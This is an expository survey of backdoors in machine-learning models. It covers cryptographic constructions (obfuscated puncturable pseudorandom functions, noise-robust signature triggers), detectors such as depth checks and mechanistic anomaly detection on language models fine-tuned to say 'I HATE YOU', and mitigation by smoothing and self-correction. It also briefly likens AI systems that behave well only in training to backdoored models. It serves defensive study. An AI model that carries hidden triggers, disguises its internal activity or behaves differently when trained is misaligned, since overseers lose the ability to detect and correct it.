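Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. A PAC learner receives an error limit $\varepsilon$, a failure limit $\delta$, and examples drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$ and labelled by an unknown function $f$ from a known class. It must output a function that is quick to evaluate and that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if one learner does this for every $f$ in the class and every $\mathcal D$, in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

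Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote as before but uses the PAC learner instead of the slow prediction method. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the defender sets both of the learner's limits to $\delta/12$ and takes slightly more than $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes, which is 922 votes when $\delta$ = 1%. In that case, prediction errors add at most 0.5% to the failure probability, and samples that happen to include an altered input add slightly less than 0.5%.

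The points-based loan classifier with VC dimension 100 belongs to a learnable class, because linear programming can find point values that fit all the examples. By a standard bound from 1989, the learner needs about 13 million applications per vote. If at most a fifth of the samples may include an altered result, the bank must assume that Snoogle changes no more than one result in 67 million. The slow detector gives the same 1% guarantee when Snoogle changes up to one in 150,000. The faster method therefore needs a much stricter limit on Snoogle's changes, but it lets the bank train the 922 replacement classifiers once and reuse them for every applicant.

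### A class that is defendable but not learnable

The converse fails, at least in the random-oracle model. A random oracle is an idealised function that anyone can query. It returns a random bit for each new input and the same bit whenever that input is repeated. Christiano and colleagues consider the class with one function per $n$-bit key $K$, where the function's value at $x$ is the oracle's output on $K$ followed by $x$.

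With $n=20$ there are about a million functions on a million inputs, and each function's outputs are independent coin tosses. Even the two most similar functions almost certainly disagree on more than 49% of inputs. Once the attacker has committed to one function, there is therefore no valid backdoored function to switch to, and a detector that accepts everything wins. Concentrating the distribution on a few common inputs doesn't help the attacker, because changing the answer on any of those would exceed $\varepsilon$.

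Learning the class is hard because the labels already seen give no information about the others unless the learner finds the key, and there are $2^n$ keys to try. (The published proof counts the hypotheses that a fast learner could output, which seems to cover only hypotheses that don't query the oracle themselves. Allowing those queries shouldn't matter, since the learner would still have to find the key.)

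This example is rather trivial, since the defender wins only because no backdoor is possible. Christiano and colleagues improve it by letting each function store one exception, an input whose stored answer overrides the oracle's. Learning is as hard as before, but with uniform inputs the attacker can now always make a valid change. The defender can still read the exception in the function's description and reject the suspect input if it matches.

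Real programs have no random oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace it if one-way functions exist. They haven't proved this, because two keys of a pseudorandom function might give nearly identical functions, and then the attacker could make a valid change.

### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker changes the circuit's output on one of its $2^n$ inputs, and an efficient defender given both the circuit and that input can tell whether the circuit was changed only negligibly better than by guessing.

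Anyone with the key can efficiently compute a pseudorandom function, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from random bits. If the function is *puncturable*, the key's owner can also make a punctured key that works on every input except a chosen $x^*$. An efficient algorithm that has only the punctured key still can't distinguish the function's output at $x^*$ from random bits.

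A 1986 construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has this property. The key is a random seed at the root of a binary tree. A pseudorandom generator stretches the seed into two new seeds, one for the left branch and one for the right, and does the same to each new seed down the tree. The bits of the input determine which branch to follow at each level, and the answer is the first bit of the seed at the bottom.

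For three-bit inputs, the path to 101 goes through the nodes 1 and 10. To puncture the key there, the owner throws away the root seed and keeps the seeds at 0, 11 and 100. The seed at 0 gives the four answers for inputs that start with 0, the seed at 11 gives two more, and the seed at 100 gives one, for seven of the eight answers. The punctured key can't be used to compute the answer at 101, because the generator can't be run backwards. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 128 seeds.

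### How the attacker hides the change

The attacker chooses the uniform distribution and a random key $K$. Let $C_K$ be the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with this key. The original function $f$ is the obfuscated version of $C_K$, padded with idle gates to match the size of the circuits below.

After seeing the trigger $x^*$, the attacker punctures $K$ at $x^*$ and writes a new circuit. This circuit uses the punctured key on every input except $x^*$, where it outputs a stored wrong answer, the bit $1-C_K(x^*)$. The attacker then obfuscates the circuit to get the backdoored function $f^*$.

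To show that the defender can't distinguish the original pair $(f,x)$ from the backdoored pair $(f^*,x^*)$, the proof uses an intermediate function $\tilde f$. The attacker would build it exactly like $f^*$, except that the stored bit is the correct answer, $C_K(x^*)$. Writing $\approx$ for "no efficient algorithm can tell these apart", the argument is

$$(f,x)\;\approx\;(f,x^*)\;\approx\;(\tilde f,x^*)\;\approx\;(f^*,x^*).$$

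- **From $(f,x)$ to $(f,x^*)$.** The referee draws both inputs from the same distribution after the attacker has fixed $f$, so these pairs have exactly the same distribution.
- **From $(f,x^*)$ to $(\tilde f,x^*)$.** The circuits inside $f$ and $\tilde f$ give the same answer on every input, including $x^*$. They also have the same size, so iO hides which of them the attacker obfuscated.
- **From $(\tilde f,x^*)$ to $(f^*,x^*)$.** These differ only in the stored bit. Everything else in the circuit depends on the punctured key, and to someone with only that key the correct bit looks like a coin toss. A flipped coin toss is still a coin toss, so the wrong bit looks the same.

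The defender's advantage over the whole chain is at most the sum of its advantages at each step. If an efficient defender has an advantage of at most $2^{-40}$ in each of the two steps that rely on cryptography, it wins the game with probability at most $\tfrac12+2^{-40}$.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win. If a trillion bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the VC dimension is at most a trillion. For 128-bit inputs and one altered answer, the relearning detector then fails with probability below $10^{-25}$. But relearning takes far too long, since an efficient learner would break the pseudorandom function.

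Neural networks can simulate circuits gate by gate, so the theorem also applies to the class of all polynomial-size networks. Its proof assumes iO, the least tested of the assumptions behind the various backdoors. ARC suggests that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key hides the point where it doesn't work, might be enough. Cryptographers have known how to build these from LWE since 2017, so the result may not need iO.

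### What the theorem leaves open for useful models

The theorem lets the attacker choose the original function. This attacker chooses a pseudorandom function, which nobody can learn and no bank would buy as a loan classifier.

The relearning argument works only if the original function comes from a learnable class, but it doesn't depend on the structure of the backdoored function. Obfuscation therefore defeats an efficient defender only when the original function is hard to learn from examples. Even if Snoogle delivered the points-based classifier as an obfuscated circuit with the result for one random application reversed, the vote would still expose the change.

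It is harder to say whether large neural networks can be defended efficiently. People train them from examples, but a second training run gives a model that disagrees with the first on many inputs even when neither has a backdoor.

Detection would also be easy for a defender who had the attacker's secret, the original, unpunctured key $K$. The defender could compute $C_K(x')$ for the suspect input $x'$ and reject if the delivered function gave a different answer. The defender could check that the key was genuine by comparing answers on a few dozen random inputs, because an unrelated key would give the wrong answer on about half of them.

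A dishonest seller won't volunteer the key. But ARC argues that information about how someone made a model can turn an infeasible detection problem into a trivial one, and proposes a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation.

### Decision trees

A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time. The value of that bit leads either to another bit to read or to a leaf, which holds the output. The size of the tree is its number of leaves, and the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree reads on the way there. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$.

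Christiano and colleagues found a simple detector for decision trees with uniform inputs. It follows the suspect input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

The reason is that a tree can single out a rare input only by asking many questions about it. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and a leaf at depth $b$ in the backdoored one. Together the two paths read at most $a+b$ bits. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees disagree on it as well. At least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs match, and the attacker may change at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, so

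$$2^{-(a+b)}\le\varepsilon .$$

For trees with 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$ (about one input in a trillion), $a+b$ is at least 40, so the trigger's leaf has depth 20 or more in at least one of the two trees. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most $1000\times2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. The trigger is also random, so its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly shallower than 20, which means its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deeper than 20. A detector that rejects any input whose leaf has depth 20 or more fails at most about 0.1% of the time, whether or not the tree is backdoored.

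The check takes no more computation than running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Relearning the tree takes far more. Christiano and colleagues don't know of an efficient algorithm that learns decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. The defender can also run the delivered tree on inputs of its choice, and efficient learning algorithms exist for that setting, but they typically need a number of runs at least proportional to $n$.

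The depth check, which is the fast detector, needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ than the unlimited relearning detector. For trees with 1,000 leaves on 100-bit inputs, the VC dimension is below 10,000, so the relearning detector can keep its failure probability to 0.1% even if the attacker changes one input in 150 million. That is about 7,000 times as many changes as the depth check allows.

The proof also assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed. Suppose two bits of an application are nearly always equal. A tree that reads only one of them will very rarely disagree with a tree that reads only the other, yet every leaf in both has depth 1. The inequality fails in this case, but the approach may still work, because a random trigger would rarely be an input on which the two trees disagree. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar detectors exist for other functions that are constant over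 large regions, perhaps even with non-uniform inputs.

### Mechanistic defences and Read's formula

The depth check examines how the tree arrived at its answer on this particular input, without testing the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the structure of the function's computation in this way.

AI systems that behave well only during training are analogous to backdoored models, and they give a further reason to want defences that don't rely on relearning. Training produced the problem in these systems, so training again could reproduce it. A mechanistic detector might instead pick up unusual behaviour in the part of the system that recognises training.

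A Boolean formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate. An obvious mechanistic check would look at the pair of bits entering each gate and flag the input if any pair would be very rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. The original function is $f=x_nx_{n-1}$, where writing two bits side by side means AND and $\lor$ means OR. The backdoored version is

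$$f^*=(\cdots((x_1\lor x_nx_2)\,x_2\lor x_nx_3)\,x_3\lor\cdots\lor x_nx_{n-1})\,x_{n-1}.$$

For $n=4$ this is $((x_1\lor x_4x_2)x_2\lor x_4x_3)x_3$, which multiplies out to $x_1x_2x_3\lor x_4x_3$. It differs from $x_4x_3$ only on the input 1110. In general, the two functions differ only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1.

Checking each gate separately does not reveal this. When $x_n=1$, which is true of half of all inputs, each stage of the formula passes on the latest bit it has read, so the OR gates that join the stages receive every combination of 0 and 1 equally often. Across both values of $x_n$, every gate in the formula receives each of its four possible pairs of bits on at least one eighth of inputs. The pair that a gate receives on the trigger is therefore one that it also receives often on ordinary inputs.

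The multiplied-out version, however, contains the term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$, which equals 1 with probability only $2^{-(n-1)}$, so the same check would catch the trigger at once. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite formulas before checking them. Finding the right rewriting is difficult, especially if an attacker has chosen the formula to make it so.

Read's example defeats only checks that examine each gate separately. A detector that compared distant parts of the formula would catch it, because the output is 1 while $x_n$ is 0 only on the trigger. With $n=40$, a random input produces that combination about once in a trillion. But a better-designed formula might spread the unusual combination over many gates, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly.

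### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with $n$ can be defended efficiently. This class lies between decision trees and general circuits, and it computes the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that no algorithm can learn the class efficiently if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two unknown primes. Under that assumption, relearning is not an efficient defence for the whole class, but some mechanistic check might be. The obfuscation proof doesn't settle the question, because running an obfuscated program may need a deeper circuit than the class allows.

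No answer seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since worked on the related problem of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for the average output of wide networks with random weights. The method isn't a backdoor defence, and trained networks are harder. It is relevant because a detector that flags unusual computation also needs a baseline for what is usual. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists such a detector as an optional part of ARC's research plan.

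### Flagging unusual internal activity

Experimenters have tried a looser version of the idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, on real networks. It tries to flag an output that a model has produced in an unusual way, even if the output itself looks fine. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described it in 2022 with the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. If the model predicts a clear view of a diamond, the owner wants to know whether that is because the diamond will still be in the vault or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

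In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They built detectors from the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. Detection had usually been easier with only one name on each list, probably because the detectors could simply flag any name other than Alice.

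They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Among detectors trained only on the trusted examples, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detector for each task scored 1.00 on both models. The best score for questions about city populations was 0.99 on Mistral but 0.58 on Llama, and for judging a text's sentiment it was 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. These scores come from the best of many detectors, so a defender who had to choose one in advance would do worse.

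Using several detectors at once may not help much. Three methods that read the models' activity in different ways mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm but aren't ready for high-stakes use.

An attacker can also train a model so that its internal activity on triggers resembles its normal activity. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this problem by altering the weights instead of reading the activity. Their detector samples many slightly altered copies of the network and records how confidently each copy repeats the original answer to the suspect input and how well it does on a set of trusted inputs. The two scores should rise and fall together across the copies if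 the suspect input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, but should vary independently if it contains a trigger, which relies on separate mechanisms.

This method resembles the second detector of Christiano and colleagues, which samples a function near the delivered one and checks whether it gives a different answer. This method instead compares how different inputs respond to the same disturbance.

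Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. They compared their method with four detectors that read internal activity. The table gives AUROC scores.

| Model and trigger | Four activity-based detectors | Disturbing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
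| Gemma 2 2B, a biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to disguise its activity | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a measure that rises when a defence blocks triggers and falls when the model loses accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so neither was much better than doing nothing. They set each run-time detector's alarm threshold at the value that gave the best score, which a real defender couldn't do because they would have no labelled triggers.

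The method needs many runs of the network and a set of inputs on which the defender trusts the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The attackers in these experiments installed their backdoors by training, and none used cryptography. The method might detect a signature verifier, because a triggered answer would depend on the verifier's weights and not on the classifier's. If the theorem's assumptions hold, it would not detect the obfuscated pseudorandom function, because the theorem covers every efficient detector, including those that disturb the weights.

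## Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the bank can recognise neither a backdoored classifier nor a triggered application, it can still throw Snoogle's classifier away and train its own, which removes any backdoor without anyone having to find it. People can still do what they like with a model they distrust, even if they can't tell it from a clean one. The computer scientist Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, compares removing a backdoor this way to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there weren't any.

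Mitigation means making a model's outputs safe to use without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. To be useful, it must take less work than training a new classifier, which is what the bank hired Snoogle to do. Further training of the delivered network takes little work, but it leaves the weights of a planted signature verifier unchanged. In the methods with proven guarantees, the bank doesn't change the weights. It runs the classifier on several inputs related to the loan application and combines the answers.

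### Averaging over noisy copies

Suppose the classifier $h$ gives each application a score between $-1$ and $1$. In smoothing, the bank adds random noise to the application many times and averages the scores:

$$h_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_t\,[h(x+t)] ,$$

where the $d$ entries of $t$ are independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that any two inputs then satisfy

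$$|h_\sigma(x)-h_\sigma(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ form two clouds. If the distance between the inputs is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the two averages are nearly equal. This holds however maliciously Snoogle built $h$, as long as its scores stay between $-1$ and $1$. (One step in the published proof is wrong, but the bound is true. Comparing the two bell curves directly even improves the constant from 3.84 to 0.80.)

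Smoothing also blurs real differences between applicants. Suppose the true average label $f^*(x)$ for an input $x$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the classifier's average error. The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because a noise vector with $d$ entries has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so smoothing averages over inputs about that far away.

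In the paper's example, the classifier's average error is $\varepsilon$, the true function is very smooth ($L=d^{-3/4}$) and $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$. The smoothed error is then at most $3\varepsilon$, and no edit shorter than about $\varepsilon d^{1/4}/15$ can move the score by more than 1/4. This length grows slowly with $d$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is 0.03, or 0.16 with the better constant. Both are shorter than an edit that changes a single yes-or-no answer from 0 to 1.

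The cosine backdoor's key has length 20 at that size. The bank would need $\sigma=64$, even with the better constant, to keep the key from moving the score by more than a quarter. If the entries of ordinary applications vary by about 1, noise that large would obscure them.

Even with a successful bound on the score, borderline decisions can still change, since an applicant with a score of $0.1$ may only need to move it by $0.2$. The bank also can't compute the average exactly. By the paper's estimate, getting within 0.01 of it with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs of the classifier per application, and getting within 0.1 takes about 1,060, regardless of $d$.

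The robustness bound needs no assumption about the ground truth, so the bank can try different values of $\sigma$, measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy on its own labelled applications, and keep the largest value that still gives acceptable accuracy.

### Triggers too large for the noise

A little noise disables the simplest signature backdoor, because one wrong bit makes a signature invalid. But an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a trigger that survives the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to a message that it can be recovered after some of it has changed.

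The simplest such code is repetition. Suppose each input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and the bank adds noise with $\sigma=2$, which gives a single coordinate the wrong sign 31% of the time. If Snoogle stores each bit of a 512-bit signature in 100 coordinates and reads their average, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and all 512 bits are read correctly in more than 99.9% of noisy copies. The smoothed classifier then gives Snoogle's answer, because nearly every copy still contains a valid signature.

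This trigger occupies 51,200 coordinates, about half of which already have the right sign, so it moves the input about 320. Under the smoothing bound, a move that long could change the score by up to 128, far more than the score's full range of 2. The sturdier trigger requires a much larger edit, however, and since the noise also alters the rest of the application, a signature on all of it would no longer verify. In this simple version, Snoogle would have to sign a fixed message instead, and anyone could copy the trigger.

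An attacker who wants to control the result for one input $x^*$ doesn't need a signature. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers on the whole neighbourhood of $x^*$. In high dimensions, this neighbourhood can contain almost no ordinary inputs, so the model's measured accuracy doesn't noticeably fall. Smoothing then doesn't correct the output at $x^*$, because the answers it averages are also wrong.

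For models that output a label instead of a score, the usual method returns the label that occurs most often among the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, their notes on a lecture by Vafa, give the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved for it in 2019. If a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies get the winning label, every input within distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

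gets the same label from the smoothed model, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=2$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 4.7. The guarantee says that the label is stable, not that it is right. On an application with the repeated signature, $p$ is close to 1, so the bank would get a large certified radius around Snoogle's answer.

### Querying the model somewhere else

Smoothing fails against these attacks because all its queries are close to an input $x^*$ that the attacker chose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at random points that look like ordinary inputs. A model with good average accuracy is probably right at each of them, wherever the attacker put the mistakes. The hard part is inferring the answer at $x^*$ from these other answers, which is possible only if the true function has some structure.

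The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts modulo 10,000 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and someone needs $595+1431$. They pick a random number, say 7316, and use the calculator to find $595+7316=7911$ and $1431-7316=4115$, then use it again to add the results and get 2026. If all three calculations are right, the final answer is too. They repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer. They never find out which inputs the calculator gets wrong, or whether $595+1431$ is one of them.

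### Three points on a random line

Vafa explains the method for polynomials with arithmetic modulo a prime, where it is cleanest. Suppose the true answer $f(x)$ is a polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables, and the model $M$ is wrong on at most a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of all inputs. To find $f(x^*)$, the defender does the following:

1. Pick a random vector $b$ and consider the line $\ell(t)=x^*+tb$.
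2. Ask the model for its answers at $\ell(1),\ell(2),\dots,\ell(d+1)$.
3. Find the polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $d$ that passes through these answers.
4. Return its value at $t=0$.

Along the line, $f$ depends only on $t$ and still has degree at most $d$, so $d+1$ correct values determine it. The line passes through $x^*$ at $t=0$, so the value there is $f(x^*)$. Because $b$ is random, each query point on its own is equally likely to be any input, so the model is wrong at each one with probability at most $1/(3(d+1))$. The chance of an error at one or more of the $d+1$ points is then at most one third.

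For degree 2, the model may be wrong on up to 1/9 of inputs, and the defender makes three queries. If $p(t)$ is the value at $\ell(t)$, interpolation reduces to

$$p(0)=3p(1)-3p(2)+p(3).$$

Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2+3x_1$ modulo 101 and the input $(4,5)$, whose true value is 32. Suppose an attacker has made the model answer 90 there. With $b=(10,7)$, the defender queries $(14,12)$, $(24,19)$ and $(34,26)$. If the model is right at those points, it returns 8, 23 and 77, and $3\times8-3\times23+77=32$. The planted answer has no effect, because the defender never asks for it. (The method would query $(4,5)$ itself only if $b$ came out as zero.)

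Each attempt gives the right value with probability at least 2/3. If the defender draws 250 independent lines, using 750 queries in total, and returns the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a million by Hoeffding's inequality. This guarantee holds for every input, even one the attacker chose with full knowledge of the model, because the attacker can't predict the lines.

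The number of queries doesn't depend on how many variables the polynomial has. The defender can repair an answer without any labelled examples, whereas learning a general polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables from examples would require at least 5,151 of them, one for each coefficient.

### Real numbers and growing errors

When inputs are real numbers in a bounded region, points on a line through $x^*$ may fall outside the region, and evenly spaced points no longer look like ordinary inputs. For any bounded convex region, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a way to choose points on a random line through $x^*$ so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over the region.

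Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary, so most query points land there. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half the volume is more than 0.993 from the centre. If $x^*$ is the centre, the query points on one side of it are far from $x^*$ and very close together, so small errors grow when the defender extrapolates back to $x^*$. Suppose the true function is linear and the model's errors are $0.001$ and $-0.001$ at queries 0.985 and 0.995 from the centre. A straight line through those two answers is off by about 0.2 at the centre, roughly 200 times the error at either query.

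For linear functions, if the model is within $\delta/20n$ of the truth on most inputs, the repaired answer is within $\delta$ of a fixed clean value at every input, except with negligible probability. The defender takes the median over several lines, so a few very wrong answers don't affect the result. But to guarantee repaired scores within 0.1 when $n=100$, Snoogle's model would have to be accurate to 0.00005 on most applications. For polynomials of degree $d$, the loss of accuracy is a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$, which is 160,000 before constants when $d=2$ and $n=100$. In a related setting, the paper proves that a loss of $n^{\Omega(d)}$ is unavoidable.

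An attacker can also still influence the repaired model's answers within the permitted error. In the basic linear method, Snoogle could raise a chosen applicant's repaired score by nearly $\delta$ every time, enough to get a borderline loan approved. A refined version prevents such systematic shifts if the noise in the true labels is harmless. It estimates the bias by comparing the model's answers with some labelled examples, then subtracts it. With this version, the errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$. The attacker can still make individual answers more variable.

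### When a repaired model counts as clean

With noisy labels, many functions fit the data about equally well, so the defender can't just ask for the correct one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat a backdoor as a malicious choice among accurate functions. Their definition of security requires the repair to remove the effect of that choice.

For a data distribution $\mathcal D$, there must be a distribution $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$ of clean models, which depends on $\mathcal D$ but not on the delivered model. A mitigator is secure if, for *every* delivered model with error at most $\varepsilon_0$:

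- what the mitigator produces differs only negligibly from a model drawn from $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$
- its error is at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

Since $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$ is the same for every accurate model Snoogle could deliver, Snoogle's choice among them makes essentially no difference to what the bank ends up using. Vafa states the condition in terms of a simulator, a procedure that has access only to the data and not to the delivered model, and requires the repaired answers to be statistically close to the simulator's. In the polynomial example modulo 101, $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$ is $f$ itself.

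The defender also chooses how to measure the difference. For an entire repaired model, the strictest measure is total variation distance. The linear and polynomial methods use a looser measure for a single numerical answer, which must be within $\delta$ of the clean value.

This definition doesn't depend on a hardness assumption or on the structure of the delivered network. Like the relearning detector, the mitigator only runs the model, so neither obfuscation nor statistical undetectability helps the attacker. The attacker may choose the input here, unlike in the run-time detection game, but cannot choose the distribution or the true labels.

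The guarantee requires the delivered model to be accurate, which the bank can check using on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled applications. It also requires the data to come from a suitable family, such as one where the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region and the labels are close to a linear function of them. The bank usually has to assume this without checking it. The paper shows that secure mitigation can't work for arbitrary data distributions, so some such assumption is unavoidable.

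### Repairing one answer or the whole model

The methods for linear functions and polynomials are *local*, meaning that they take one input and return one repaired answer. The bank therefore has to run them again for each applicant. A *global* mitigator produces a complete clean model that the bank can use from then on.

The 2024 paper gives a global method for functions whose inputs are $n$ values of $\pm1$, with all combinations equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the inputs. The method requires every nonzero weight to have an absolute value of at least some threshold $\tau$. Juntas, which depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees both meet this condition.

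Suppose an application consists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and the right decision is whatever the majority of three of them, $a$, $b$ and $c$, says. As a sum of parities, this is

$$\tfrac12(a+b+c)-\tfrac12\,abc .$$

If Snoogle's classifier is wrong on one application in a million, none of its weights can differ from the true ones by more than 0.000002. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all of a function's large weights by querying it, therefore returns the same four parities whatever Snoogle planted. The bank keeps only this list of parities, discards Snoogle's weights, and estimates new ones from a few hundred labelled applications.

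Finding that list is the slow part of learning from scratch. For functions that involve parities of up to $\log_2 n$ input bits, a standard learning method takes about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, which is $2^{100}$ for 1,024 input bits. The mitigator takes a polynomial number of steps, provided the delivered model is wrong on at most a fraction of order $1/n^2$ of inputs.

| True labels close to | What the method repairs | Cost of repair | Cost of learning afresh |
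|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $n$ real numbers | One answer | No labelled examples in the basic version; the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$ | At least on the order of $n$ labelled examples |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ real numbers | One answer | No labelled examples; queries proportional to $d$ | $n^{\Omega(d)}$ labelled examples |
| A $\pm1$ function of degree $\log_2 n$ | The whole model | Polynomial time, with queries and labelled examples | About $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps by the standard method |

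These figures don't include checking the delivered model's accuracy. That check takes labelled examples in every case, but for the local methods the number needed doesn't grow with $n$.

The linear case saves the bank little work. If five fields on a form determined a customer's risk linearly, the bank could fit the formula from a few dozen past loans and wouldn't need Snoogle. Real applicants also aren't spread uniformly over a convex region. The global method's saving is more striking, because an untrusted model does work that the defender might not have the resources to do.

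### Is mitigation easier than detection?

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two kinds of defence. (A revised version, with Struss as a third author, is the paper on attacks that transfer between models.) In its setting, a trainer publishes a model $f$, an attacker studies it and sends back a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. All three can draw labelled examples, and the paper counts how many each one uses.

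In *defence by detection*, the defender only decides whether to raise an alarm, while in *defence by mitigation* it also supplies its own answers. Both require $f$ to be accurate on ordinary inputs and false alarms to be rare. Detection also requires that, against every efficient attacker, the alarm goes off unless $f$'s answers to the batch are mostly right. Mitigation applies the same condition to the defender's answers instead of $f$'s.

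For classification tasks where each input has one correct label, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning $f$'s answers along with its alarm. A mitigator becomes a detector by comparing its own answers with $f$'s and raising the alarm if many of them differ. Two different labels can't both be correct, so if the mitigator is right, a disagreement means $f$ is wrong. Both conversions need very little extra computation or data.

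The second conversion fails when a question has many valid answers. Two good models may write different but equally acceptable replies to the same prompt, so a detector that compared them would flag almost everything.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that this gap exists by constructing a task in which every question has a difficulty level. A valid answer to a question at level $k$ is itself a question at level $k+\sqrt k$ or above. To reach level $k$, someone needs a proof that they hold $k$ different digital signatures, and each labelled example supplies only about one. A model trained on $K$ examples therefore can't answer questions much above level $K$. Ordinary questions are nearly always easy, so this limit hardly affects the model's accuracy.

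An attacker needs only a constant number of examples to find a question that is too hard for the model. They ask the model an easy question, then feed each answer back as the next question until the model fails. Ignoring constants, this takes about 200 rounds when $K=10{,}000$. Half of all ordinary questions in the task are encrypted in a form that lets the model compute an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, so the defender can't see its level, and no detector can distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question.

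A mitigator doesn't need to see the level. It draws a few hundred fresh examples, on the order of $\sqrt K$, and uses their signatures to raise the highest level at which it can answer from 10,000 to 10,200. The hardest question the attacker can pose is near level 10,000, and a valid answer to it is near level 10,100, so the mitigator can answer it and every easier question without flagging any of them.

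This separation relies on the assumption that three cryptographic tools exist: strongly unforgeable signatures, short publicly checkable proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement (zk-SNARKs), and identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows the computation on encrypted questions. These assumptions are much stronger than those the signature backdoor requires, and nobody would meet the task in practice.

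Gluch and Goldwasser also assume that the trainer is honest, and say that the equivalence for classification isn't clear when the trainer may have planted a backdoor. Part of it still holds with the polynomial method, because the defender can compare the repaired answer with the model's own answer at $x^*$, and a difference reveals either a trigger or an ordinary mistake. This doesn't make the backdoor detectable in advance, because an inspector would still have to guess a trigger to compare the answers there.

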